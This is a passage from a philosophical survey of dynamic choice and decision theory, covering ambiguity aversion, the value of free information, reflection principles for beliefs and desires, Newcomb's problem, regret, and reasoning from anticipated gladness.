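| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This is a simple case of the maxmin model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. In that model, an agent considers a set of probability measures and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity".

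Suppose the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions each measure in her set on this. If the urn contains B black balls, the probability of red is 30/(30 + B), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she now prefers to bet on red. But if yellow also carried a prize, she preferred at the start to plan on betting on black.

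This gives her a reason to avoid free information. Suppose she bets on red or black and wins £90 if the ball is either yellow or the colour she chose, and that she values money at face value. If she has to bet before learning anything, she bets on black. She then wins if the ball is black or yellow, which in the worst case is worth 2/3 × £90 = £60. If she first finds out whether the ball is yellow, she can foresee that she will bet on red whenever it isn't. She then wins if the ball is red or yellow, which in the worst case is worth £30. She would therefore pay up to £30 not to find out.

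Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard this aversion to information as evidence that Ellsberg's preferences are a mistake. They suggest that people learn to distrust unknown odds when an opponent might have fixed them, and then apply the same caution to an urn that nobody has any reason to rig.

### Good's theorem

An agent who maximises expected utility and conditions on what they learn has no reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, though *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

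Let e stand for each possible result of an observation and a for each available act. The value of choosing now is

maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

and the value of observing first and then choosing is

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

The first expression uses one act for every result, while the second uses the best act for each result. The second can't be lower, and it is higher if some result the agent thinks possible would make her strictly prefer a different act.

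With her original credence of 0.3 in rain and no forecast, Ines goes to the outdoor concert, for an expected value of 7. With a perfect forecast, she goes outdoors when it will be dry and indoors when it will rain, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather, the expected value is 7.88. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the expected value stays at 7, because even after a forecast of rain she would put the chance of dry weather at about 61% and go outdoors.

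Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false if stated without the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not itself leave the agent worse off, and it must not affect whatever the acts' success depends on. For example, Ines has a good reason not to look at the set list if knowing the encore in advance would spoil the concert.

The urn is a different kind of exception, since finding out whether the ball is yellow doesn't spoil anything. The theorem fails there because the bettor's later choice isn't the one she would now make for herself. *Can free evidence be bad?* examines a more general form of the conflict. It finds it compelling both that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs, but shows that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing decision theories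 for them. That result depends partly on how an agent with imprecise beliefs should approach a sequence of choices, which is disputed.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose the bettor can choose between two tickets. Ticket A pays £45 if the ball is red or black and £90 if it is yellow. Ticket B also pays £90 for yellow, but if the ball isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets on red or black, winning £90 if she is right. At the start, ticket A has a worst-case value of £45. Ticket B has a worst-case value of £60 if she will later bet on black and £30 if she will bet on red.

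- **Naive choice.** She takes ticket B because she plans to bet on black. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red.
- **Sophisticated choice.** She foresees that she would bet on red, so she takes ticket A.
- **Resolute choice.** She takes ticket B and bets on black, because that was her plan.

Naive choice is hard to defend because it can lead to a sure loss. Suppose a naive bettor holds a "red or yellow" ticket. She pays £1 to swap it for a "black or yellow" ticket, whose worst case is better. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another £1 to swap back. If it is yellow, either ticket pays £90. Whatever the colour, she ends up £1 or £2 worse off than if she had kept the first ticket. Siniscalchi rejects naive choice for this reason, as do Al-Najjar and Weinstein.

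Sophisticated choice comes from the economist Robert Strotz, who advised agents to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Critics object that this treats one person as a series of people playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi replies that we can describe sophistication using only the agent's present preferences among decision trees. If an agent would like to commit herself to black, but values a tree that offers both black and red no more than one that offers only red, she evidently expects to choose red.

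On this account, the bettor doesn't want the information because she wants to commit to her bet in advance. If she could leave binding instructions to bet on black, she would not mind learning whether the ball was yellow. Siniscalchi argues that without such instructions, finding out gives her information but takes away her ability to commit, and that it is reasonable for her to weigh the gain against the loss.

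Another of Siniscalchi's examples shows that information can retain some value for such an agent. Suppose a signal is right 80% of the time about which of two bets will win, and the winning bet pays £100 more than the losing one. The agent considers two probability measures, one on which the first bet usually wins and one on which the second does. If she could commit to following the signal, she would pay £70 for it. If she couldn't commit, she would pay only £10, because after seeing the signal she would bet against it. Under each measure, one of the two signals is always wrong, so betting with the signal has a worst-case probability of winning of zero, while betting against it has a worst-case probability of 1/9.

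This example helps show that a sophisticated agent need not refuse information, but it makes her way of updating look worse. She knows before seeing the signal that it is 80% reliable on either measure, yet after seeing it she acts against it, whichever way it points.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein test whether preferences are rational by asking whether the agent would stand by them after someone explained their implications. For instance, people usually give up the belief that a combination of events is more probable than one of the events alone once they see why it's wrong. Siniscalchi accepts the test but argues that some people could pass it and still keep Ellsberg's preferences. If they do, a critic who objects to their dynamic inconsistency is only expressing a different taste. That reply protects the bettor from a charge of confusion, but it also protects almost any pattern of preference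 from criticism if the agent holds to it stubbornly enough.

A dynamically consistent agent, whose earlier and later preferences don't conflict, can still be averse to information if we give up reduction, the assumption that she doesn't care how she receives it. Li (2015) proved that without reduction, such an agent is averse to partial information exactly when her preferences have a property called event complementarity, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion.

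### Machina's case against consequentialism

A resolute agent could force herself to follow the plan. But she could also prefer it when the time comes if she stopped being a consequentialist. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that risks an agent has already borne may still matter to her. On this view, she has consumed those risks as she would a meal, and what she has already consumed can reasonably affect what she wants next.

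In a familiar example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. After the coin favours the daughter, the son asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to just giving his sister the treat. She can reasonably answer that he has already had his chance. A strict consequentialist with her preferences, who considers only what can still happen, would have to toss again after every toss, and so would never hand over the treat.

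We could save consequentialism by counting the history as part of the outcome, so that "she gets the treat after a fair toss" and "she gets the treat" are different outcomes. But as with the dinner guest's apple, if any difference in history can make a different outcome, consequentialism no longer rules anything out.

The same reasoning can explain why the bettor should stick with black. She chose it because black and yellow together covered a known 60 balls. Learning that the ball isn't yellow removes yellow's part of that protection, but her later preferences can still take account of the protection she had. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed updating rules of this kind, in which the agent's preferences after new information depend on the whole decision tree and on the plan she intended to follow.

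Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent must take sunk costs into account. Suppose the bettor can pay £10 for a ticket that pays £90 if the ball is yellow. If she doesn't buy it, her preferred plan is to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow; if she does, it is to bet on black. Either way, once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, neither the £10 nor the ticket can affect what she stands to win. She faces the same two bets on the same urn, but her choice depends on whether she bought the ticket.

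Siniscalchi shares some of this discomfort but replies that someone who gives up consequentialism wants choices to depend on the past. This is a fair defence of the theory's coherence, but it doesn't show that every past risk should matter equally. In the mother's case, the first toss gave each child a fair chance, and tossing again would be unfair to the daughter. It is much less clear in the urn case why a prize the bettor can no longer win should affect which colour she bets on.

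Dropping consequentialism also makes planning harder, because the agent may have to keep track of everything that has happened. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) assumes dynamic consistency but lets an agent value the same future differently after a traumatic history than after an elating one. It shows how to group histories that leave the agent with the same preferences, which can make planning manageable. Grouping may not help much if every difference in history matters to the agent.

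### Changing the beliefs instead

We can also keep dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the beliefs an agent may have. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) discusses the result that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of probability measures is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one of its probabilities for what she will learn with any of its conditional probabilities for what comes afterwards. If her set isn't rectangular, she can add measures until it is.

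For the urn, this repair adds probabilities that the bettor knows are wrong. The bettor knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red, so the probability of red is 1/3. The original set allows yellow any probability from 0 to 2/3, and allows red, given that the ball isn't yellow, any probability from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must contain every combination of the two. One combination gives yellow a probability of 2/3 and red a third of what is left, so the overall probability of red is 1/9. Another gives yellow a probability of 0 and makes red certain.

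With the larger set, "black or yellow" has a worst case of 0, while "red or yellow" still has a worst case of 1/3. The bettor now prefers red throughout, so her plan and her choice no longer conflict. But she has had to give up Ellsberg's preferences and take seriously some probabilities that she knows are wrong. Rectangular sets make more sense when an agent's uncertainty comes in separate stages.

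### Statistical rules that look wrong after the data

Statisticians often choose a decision rule before they see any data. One popular standard is minimax regret. A rule's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it does on average than the best choice for someone who knew the state. The minimax-regret rule has the lowest maximum regret across all states.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine whether a person would still want to follow such a rule after seeing the results. In an example from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, 550 of 1,000 patients (55%) recover on an old treatment, and 99 of 100 (99%) recover on a new one. When a trial assigns patients by tossing a fair coin, the minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by its number of recoveries minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores 550 − 500 = 50 and the new one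 scores 99 − 50 = 49, so the rule recommends the old treatment.

One way to justify a minimax-regret rule is to find prior credences that would lead an expected-utility maximiser to choose it too. The usual candidates are the least favourable credences, which make the lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. Lim and Park prove that, in this problem, all such credences assign probability one to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. But the observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

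The example is extreme, since fair coins would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park found milder cases in data from an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told about half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home, and recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In 18 overlapping subgroups, the minimax-regret rule would withhold this information even though a conventional test at the 10% level favoured providing it. In one subgroup, 23.3% of the 30 informed men signed their wives up, compared with 6.2% of the 16 uninformed men. Only two of the 18 cases passed the stricter 5% test, and in a search through many subgroups some will pass by luck. Even so, the cases show that someone who adopted the rule could easily be tempted to abandon it.

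Minimax regret can be defended to some extent. It guarantees a level of performance across all the data that might appear, and it comes with no standard account of what to prefer after one particular result. A statistician who can commit to the rule in advance may decide that the guarantee is worth a few strange recommendations. Lim and Park offer an alternative for people who can't commit. Following Strotz's advice, the person anticipates how she will judge the options after each possible result. She needs credences about what data will appear, but not about every possible effect of the treatments. In one version, she considers only the effects that fit the data reasonably well and minimises her worst-case regret over those. For two treatments, this means choosing whichever did better in the sample.

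### Redrawing the range of uncertainty

A plan can also fail because an agent rebuilds her set of probabilities after each piece of news. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) gives the example of a retailer that updates its estimate of demand and then draws a new range around the estimate.

Suppose demand is either high or low, and the retailer at first gives high demand a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, with 0.5 as its central estimate. It then sees a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if demand is high and a 20% chance if it is low. Conditioning moves the central estimate to 0.8 and the range to between about 0.63 and 0.90, but the retailer draws a new range from 0.7 to 0.9. It must choose between a safe option worth 0.3 and a risky one that gains 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. With the conditioned range, the risky option has a worst-case value of about 0.26,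 so the earlier plan was to choose the safe option. With the new range, its worst-case value is 0.4, so the retailer chooses the risky option.

The conflict arises even though the retailer updated its central estimate correctly. Yanç shows that the conflict is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to become less uncertain. If evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in every direction, a redrawn range always agrees with conditioning only if its width stays fixed in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of high demand against low). Such a range can't shrink to a single intermediate probability as data accumulate. An organisation that wants its range to shrink this way will sometimes have to judge old plans by a new standard, though it will reverse a decision only if the options are close enough for the difference to matter.

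### Evidence from a source the agent distrusts

Some apparent failures to condition have a more innocent explanation. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model an agent who isn't sure that a source of information works as advertised. Let p(ω) be her prior credence in a state ω, σ(s | ω) the advertised probability of the signal s in that state, and ρ(s | ω) its probability on her alternative account of the source. If her trust in the advertised account is τ, her new credence in ω is proportional to

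p(ω) × [τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)]

Suppose a forecaster claims to issue rain warnings on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. If Ines trusts this claim completely, a warning raises her credence in rain from 0.3 to about 0.63. Now suppose her trust is only 0.5, and she thinks that if the claim is false, the forecaster issues warnings half the time whatever the weather. A warning then raises her credence to only about 0.44, which is still above 0.4, so she chooses the indoor concert.

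Now suppose the forecaster also has a red warning, which is meant to be issued on 8% of wet days and 2% of dry ones. The ratio is the same as before, so if Ines trusted the forecaster completely, her credence in rain would again be 0.63. But if she thinks an unreliable forecaster would issue red warnings half the time, seeing one makes her trust the forecaster less. Her credence in rain then rises only to about 0.32, and she goes outdoors.

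Ines is conditioning correctly on a broader set of possibilities, although she would seem to be updating badly to someone who took the advertised figures at face value. Noor and Yang also show that she satisfies a version of the sure-thing principle for sources. If she would prefer one option whichever of two sources produced a signal, she prefers it when she doesn't know which source it was. An agent who broke this rule might pay to switch options before learning the source and then switch back afterwards, which would guarantee a loss.

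This sort of distrust seems common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they didn't fully trust how their information was produced. So before we criticise someone for abandoning a plan after getting new information, we need to know what she thought of the source when she made the plan.

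## Whether to want now what one expects to want later

If Ines can tell on Monday that by Saturday she will have good reasons to prefer the museum, it seems odd for her to keep preferring the walk until then. Philosophers developed this idea for beliefs before applying it to desires.

### Reflection for beliefs

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a reasonable person's credences should fit her expectations about her own later credences. If P₁ is her credence now and P₂ her credence at a later time, his reflection principle requires that, for any proposition A:

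P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

So on the supposition that Ines will be 63% confident of rain on Thursday, she should be 63% confident of it now. She doesn't yet know what her credence on Thursday will be, but as *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) explains, the law of total probability turns the principle into one about averages:

P₁(A) = Σ x × P₁(P₂(A) = x)

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3 and she is waiting for the forecast that is right 80% of the time. She should give a probability of 0.38 to a forecast of rain and 0.62 to a forecast of dry weather. A forecast of rain would raise her credence in rain to about 0.63, and a forecast of dry weather would lower it to about 0.10. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probabilities of the forecasts, is 0.3, her present credence.

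Van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) gave a weaker version for people whose credences are vague. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. Suppose a weather forecaster announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain, and updates the figure overnight. If the forecaster's procedures would lead to a figure below 20% by morning whatever data came in, something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast.

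Van Fraassen had earlier defended reflection with betting arguments, but by 1995 he thought they rested on too simple a model of decision. He still used trades to introduce the idea, including one that concerns values instead of beliefs. A boy values one block as much as three marbles, and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He would be willing to trade three marbles for one block now and nine blocks for three marbles next year, which would leave him with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks.

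Reflection fails if a person expects to think badly later. Someone who knows that a blow to the head will make her believe the Earth is flat shouldn't believe it now. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) therefore limits the principle to agents who are certain that they will condition on true evidence. According to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Briggs considers an agent who conditions correctly but suspects that she will forget something or reason wrongly to be self-doubting, not incoherent.

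### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applied the averaged principle to desires. If Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later, Desire Reflection requires:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

where E₁ is the average she now expects. Since desirabilities have no natural zero or unit, it isn't obvious what it means for them to be equal at two different times. Arntzenius requires only that some permissible choice of scales makes the equation true.

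A person can satisfy this principle while expecting her tastes to change. She may like bananas better than oranges today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. She violates it if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch but knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

Arntzenius's first argument for the principle is a money pump. A stand outside your door supplies you with orange juice every morning. Today you would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead in two days. You know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to switch that order back to juice. If the merchant lets you make both changes, you end up with your original order and 20 cents less. Arntzenius accepts that you could foresee this and decline to switch, but he still finds the reversal worrying, much as he finds cyclic preferences worrying. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because cyclic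 preferences conflict at a single time and yours don't.

His second argument is better, but it supports only a weaker principle. Suppose a friend started with the same credences and utilities as you and then learned something more. The friend can't tell you what it was, but can advise you how to act. Surely you should follow the advice. A later self who differs from you only in having more information is like this friend, so your present desires should equal the average of the desires you expect her to have. Arntzenius calls this Weak Desire Reflection. It forbids violations of Desire Reflection that arise merely from conditioning on evidence. Since the friend must share your utilities, the argument gives you no reason to defer to a later self whose tastes have changed.

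### Newcomb's problem

Arntzenius uses the weak principle to choose between two theories of rational decision. In Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. Mary values money at face value.

Evidential decision theory, which grew out of Jeffrey's account of desirability, weights the outcomes of an act by their probabilities given that the agent performs it. Taking Box A alone is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while taking both boxes is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. On this theory, Mary should take only Box A.

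Now suppose Mary types her choice into a computer an hour before anyone acts on it. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes, though by then she isn't certain what she typed. If box A is empty, choosing it alone is worth 0 and choosing both is worth 1. If it holds $10, the values are 10 and 11. So whatever she sees, she will prefer to have typed "both", and she knows this before she types. This reversal in her preference violates Weak Desire Reflection, because it happens only because she conditions on evidence.

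Causal decision theory considers only what an act would bring about, and ignores what it merely indicates. In David Lewis's version, the agent lists the causal situations K she might be in. Each one settles how outcomes depend on what she does. She then weights the value of an act in each situation by her credence in that situation, without supposing that she performs the act:

CU(a) = Σ Cr(K) × EU_K(a)

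Here the situations are "box A is empty" and "box A holds $10". If Mary's credence that it holds $10 is p, taking it alone is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 1. Two boxes are better by 1 whatever p is. If she thinks at first that she is equally likely to take one box or both, then p is 0.5, and the values are as follows:

| | Box A alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking, evidential theory | 9 | 2 |
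| Before looking, causal theory | 5 | 6 |
| After seeing an empty box A | 0 | 1 |
| After seeing $10 in box A | 10 | 11 |

Mary expects to see the $10 with probability 0.5, so the last two rows average to 5 and 6, which match the causal values but not the evidential ones. More generally, looking in the boxes can change only Mary's credences in the causal situations. Reflection for beliefs requires her later credences to average to her present ones, so causal decision theory passes the test.

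But the causal theory also leads to a foreseeable reversal. Before the predictor fills the boxes, Mary would pay to commit herself to taking only one, because the commitment would affect his prediction. Once he has filled them, she would rather take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival theory, objects that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, whereas by her own theory a causal decision theorist should stop using it for future problems of this kind as soon as she can. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Mary's preference changes because she can no longer influence the prediction, not because she has learned what is in the boxes, so the reversal doesn't violate Weak Desire Reflection.

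### A ticket she is sure to wish she hadn't bought

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection* (2008), argues that even the weak principle is false, using a case without a predictor. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, she still has a 0.01% chance because of an administrative error. The expected value is therefore $499 if she buys and 10 cents if she doesn't.

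Later, Mary has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, but she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy one, since she would then have $1 more ($1,000 instead of $999 if she won). So she can be certain beforehand that she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, yet she would be foolish not to buy one.

The averages don't match for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. If Mary is confident that she will buy a ticket, she has about a 50% chance of learning that she won. "I didn't buy a ticket" would then be worth $1,000 to her, so its average later value is about $500. But its present value is 10 cents, because Jeffrey's formula weights winning by its probability given that she doesn't buy, which is tiny.

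Schwarz thinks that the following principle, modelled on van Fraassen's original one, is quite plausible for people who will change their desires only in response to evidence:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

Mary satisfies it. "I didn't buy a ticket" will be worth $1,000 to her only if she wins, and winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her. (Schwarz takes the desirability of A given B to be the desirability of A and B together, the definition that Bradley rejected.) But an evidential decision theorist also satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes will be worth 11 only if box A holds $10, and taking both in that case is already worth 11. The conditional principle is safer than Arntzenius's, but we can't use it to choose between the two theories.

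Causal decision theorists can also resist the lottery example by asking what would have happened if Mary had chosen differently. When she learns that she won, she should be almost certain that she had a ticket and that she would have won nothing without it. She should then be glad she bought it, even though the best possible news would be that she won without paying. In a later post, *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz similarly distinguishes how welcome news is from how worthwhile a choice is. He accepts that reflection fails for preferences about news. But he finds it highly plausible that if one option is the better choice whatever the answer to some question, it is the better choice when we don't know the answer.

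### Information that comes before the choice

Another way to answer Schwarz is to restrict Weak Desire Reflection to information that Mary could get before she acts. This fits the argument from the better-informed friend, whose advice has to arrive in time. Before Mary chose, a friend who had looked in the boxes could tell her to take both. In the lottery case, a friend might know in advance whether the ticket is a winner, and if so would advise her to buy it. But the friend couldn't ordinarily know whether Mary will win without first knowing whether she will buy. The restriction therefore excludes the lottery result but still lets Arntzenius use Newcomb's problem against evidential decision theory.

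The principle that one should want now what one expects to want later faces a problem if someone can see the future. Schwarz discusses an example adapted from Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, so he should buy it. Then a time traveller tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed reasons that if the soldier is going to die, the armour would be a waste of money, and if he is going to live, he doesn't need it. So he should buy drink whatever the time traveller says, even though he should have bought armour if she hadn't come.

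Schwarz doesn't accept this. If the soldier learns that he will die and then decides against armour, he should think it quite likely that armour would have saved him, so he can hardly be content with his decision. Schwarz suspects that people will divide over this case just as they do over Newcomb's problem. If so, it is not independent evidence for either side.

Arntzenius has a similar example in which Mary, an evidential decision theorist, loses money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, for an average gain of 70 cents, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, for an average loss of 70 cents. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win her bet. Whichever he says, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox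 every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist who bases her choice on each team's chance of winning bets on the Yankees.

Arntzenius offered this example in reply to the complaint that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent. Even if it works, it shows only that each theory does better in some cases, so average winnings won't settle the dispute.

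In both examples the information comes before the choice but concerns something that depends on the choice. So it would be better to restrict the principle to facts that the act can't affect. Kment builds a similar idea into a theory of choice in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Kment judges an option by the probability of a good outcome if the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. The restricted principle excludes the lottery result, the soldier's survival and Mary's winning her bet, but includes the contents of the boxes. That answers Schwarz's counterexample, but it makes the argument against evidential decision theory less independent, because a defender of that theory will ask why it matters whether a fact is causally independent of the act, and the two sides already disagree about whether it does.

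### Choosing what one will regret

Arntzenius thinks that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, which is why he named his paper after Edith Piaf's song. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts Weak Desire Reflection but denies that Arntzenius's claim follows from it. In his main example, which comes from Andy Egan, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot called Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. She knows that 20% of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% manage to shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of those without it, only 10% manage to shoot, but they never miss.

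At first, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so shooting has a causal value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But deciding to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion. If she decides to shoot, her credence in the lesion rises to two thirds, the value of shooting falls to about −17, and she will wish she had decided against it. If she decides against shooting, her credence falls to about 0.05, the value of shooting rises to about 8, and she will wish she had decided to shoot.

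Arntzenius thinks this instability is a problem for causal decision theory. He proposes that a rational agent should keep adjusting her credences about what she will do until she has no further reason to change them, even if this leaves her partly undecided.

Joyce thinks that causal decision theory, properly understood, already requires this kind of deliberation. Someone who acts on the initial figure of 20% ignores free evidence from her own inclinations, like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. As the agent leans towards shooting, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and shooting looks worse. Leaning away has the opposite effect. She settles when her credence in the lesion is 25%, at which point shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Joyce concludes that she may rationally do either, though she will regret whichever she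 does.

To explain why, he asks whether a regret is warranted, meaning she would still have it if she knew all the relevant facts. Once her credence in the lesion is 25%, there is a 25% chance that shooting would warrant regret because she would lose 30, and a 75% chance that not shooting would warrant regret because she would miss gaining 10. Since 0.25 × 30 and 0.75 × 10 are both 7.5, the two risks are equal.

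Foreseen regret still matters if it is evidence about the consequences. Suppose you are about to eat a very hot pepper for the first time, and an expert says that you will deeply regret it. You now have reason to think that eating it will be horrible, so its expected value falls. The agent facing Alfred has no reason to change her mind, because she has already taken into account everything she can know before deciding.

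Many people still feel that she shouldn't shoot. Joyce suspects that they are favouring the status quo, and points out that some feel less comfortable about not shooting if Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. His view is harder to accept when the link between shooting and having the lesion is almost perfect, since anyone who decides to shoot will then be nearly certain that she will miss. Joyce replies that anyone who decides not to shoot will be nearly certain that she has passed up a shot that would have hit. The agent can therefore expect to regret either decision, so regret alone can't settle what she should do.

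### "I'll be glad I did it"

In the cases so far, the agents' fundamental preferences have stayed the same, and only new evidence has changed their minds. But people also expect to form new attachments. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with an ordinary example, in which Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means that she will prefer what she did to the alternative, whatever her mood.

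The same reasoning seems to go wrong elsewhere. Suppose parents are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, their child will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose character and friendships have been shaped partly by deafness. They will love the person he has become and won't wish that he had turned out completely different, so they will be glad they decided against the implant. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will likewise love her child and be glad she conceived. Yet few people would accept this as a reason for a fourteen-year-old to conceive.

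Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that a person should already prefer something if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values. These conditions exclude some easy counterexamples, such as someone who expects a drug to make her happy with terrible choices.

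Harman denies that love distorts the later preferences, a claim that might otherwise save the principle. The young mother may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably prefer that the child she has should exist. But before she conceives, she doesn't love this child, so she has nothing to weigh against the good reasons for waiting. A preference can therefore be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing in between. For this reason, Harman thinks reflection could hold for beliefs but not for desires. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but it can be reasonable to prefer something that isn't best.

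The case of the deaf child is more controversial. Harman believes that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, and that the parents should choose the implant. However, her objection to the principle depends only on the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer going without the implant. The case of the young mother avoids this dispute but has its own complication, since waiting wouldn't have been better for the child she actually has.

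A simpler objection to this sort of reasoning is that it leads to a contradiction. If the fourteen-year-old waits and has a child in her twenties, she will be glad she waited. Reasoning from future gladness, she could therefore conclude both that she should conceive now and that she shouldn't. Harman agrees that this proves something is wrong, but she doesn't think it explains the mistake. We could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that each choice is reasonable, but that would still be false, because it is unreasonable for the girl to conceive now.

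An agent also shouldn't just choose whatever would make her most glad. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely manage and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She shouldn't have another child, even though she would be intensely glad of the child if she had it and only mildly glad if she didn't. People feel less strongly about having been prudent than about a child they love.

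These cases count against Desire Reflection but not Weak Desire Reflection, since the preferences change through love and not conditioning on evidence. Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that her principle might also survive if it made an exception for love. She replied that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe the restricted one. That seems too quick, because the argument from the better-informed friend supports deferring to a later self who has only learned more, whether or not we should defer to one who has also come to love someone.

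Harman still thinks the reasoning about the paper is good. Working on it will make her glad because it is the better thing to do, so her future gladness is evidence that working is better. Future gladness is normally such evidence, but not if it would come from an attachment, misleading information or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

### Deciding for someone else

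Parents often tell their children, "You'll be glad I did it." *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) asks whether such a prediction can show that a decision is a permissible way to treat the child, even if it isn't the best one. Gerald Dworkin defended such reasoning in 1983, describing parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will eventually see the wisdom of them. A practical advantage of this reasoning is that parents who can't imagine what an experience would be like for their child can ask adults who have lived through something similar.

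But it can also seem to justify terrible things. Howard retells the story of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, he would have had no right to break the boy's legs.

Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one option. Someone choosing between working on a paper and catching up with an old friend might be glad of either choice, even without any attachment. So for Howard, predicted gladness never justifies a decision by itself. It can justify a decision if the person affected will reasonably be glad of that decision and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Working on the paper meets this condition if Harman would have regretted going to the film.

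The clown would probably have been glad either way, so Howard also asks how each preference would form. People with few options sometimes come to prefer what they can still get, without realising it. The father intends to narrow his son's options, so he can't tell whether the son's later gratitude would be a genuine endorsement or a way of coping. There is no such doubt about the gladness the son would feel if his father left his legs alone, so leaving them alone is permissible.

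In the case of the deaf baby, Howard doesn't share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf. A mother can reasonably believe that a child without an implant has as wide a range of worthwhile lives open to him, though some goals will be harder to reach. If so, the child would reasonably be glad of either decision, and the mother has to decide on other grounds. This conclusion depends on a disputed judgement about which options the child would lose, and a parent who judged differently could reach a different answer by the same test. The test also doesn't settle what the fourteen-year-old should do, since she would be glad either way. Harman can tell her to wait only by appealing directly to how much better her life would go if she did.

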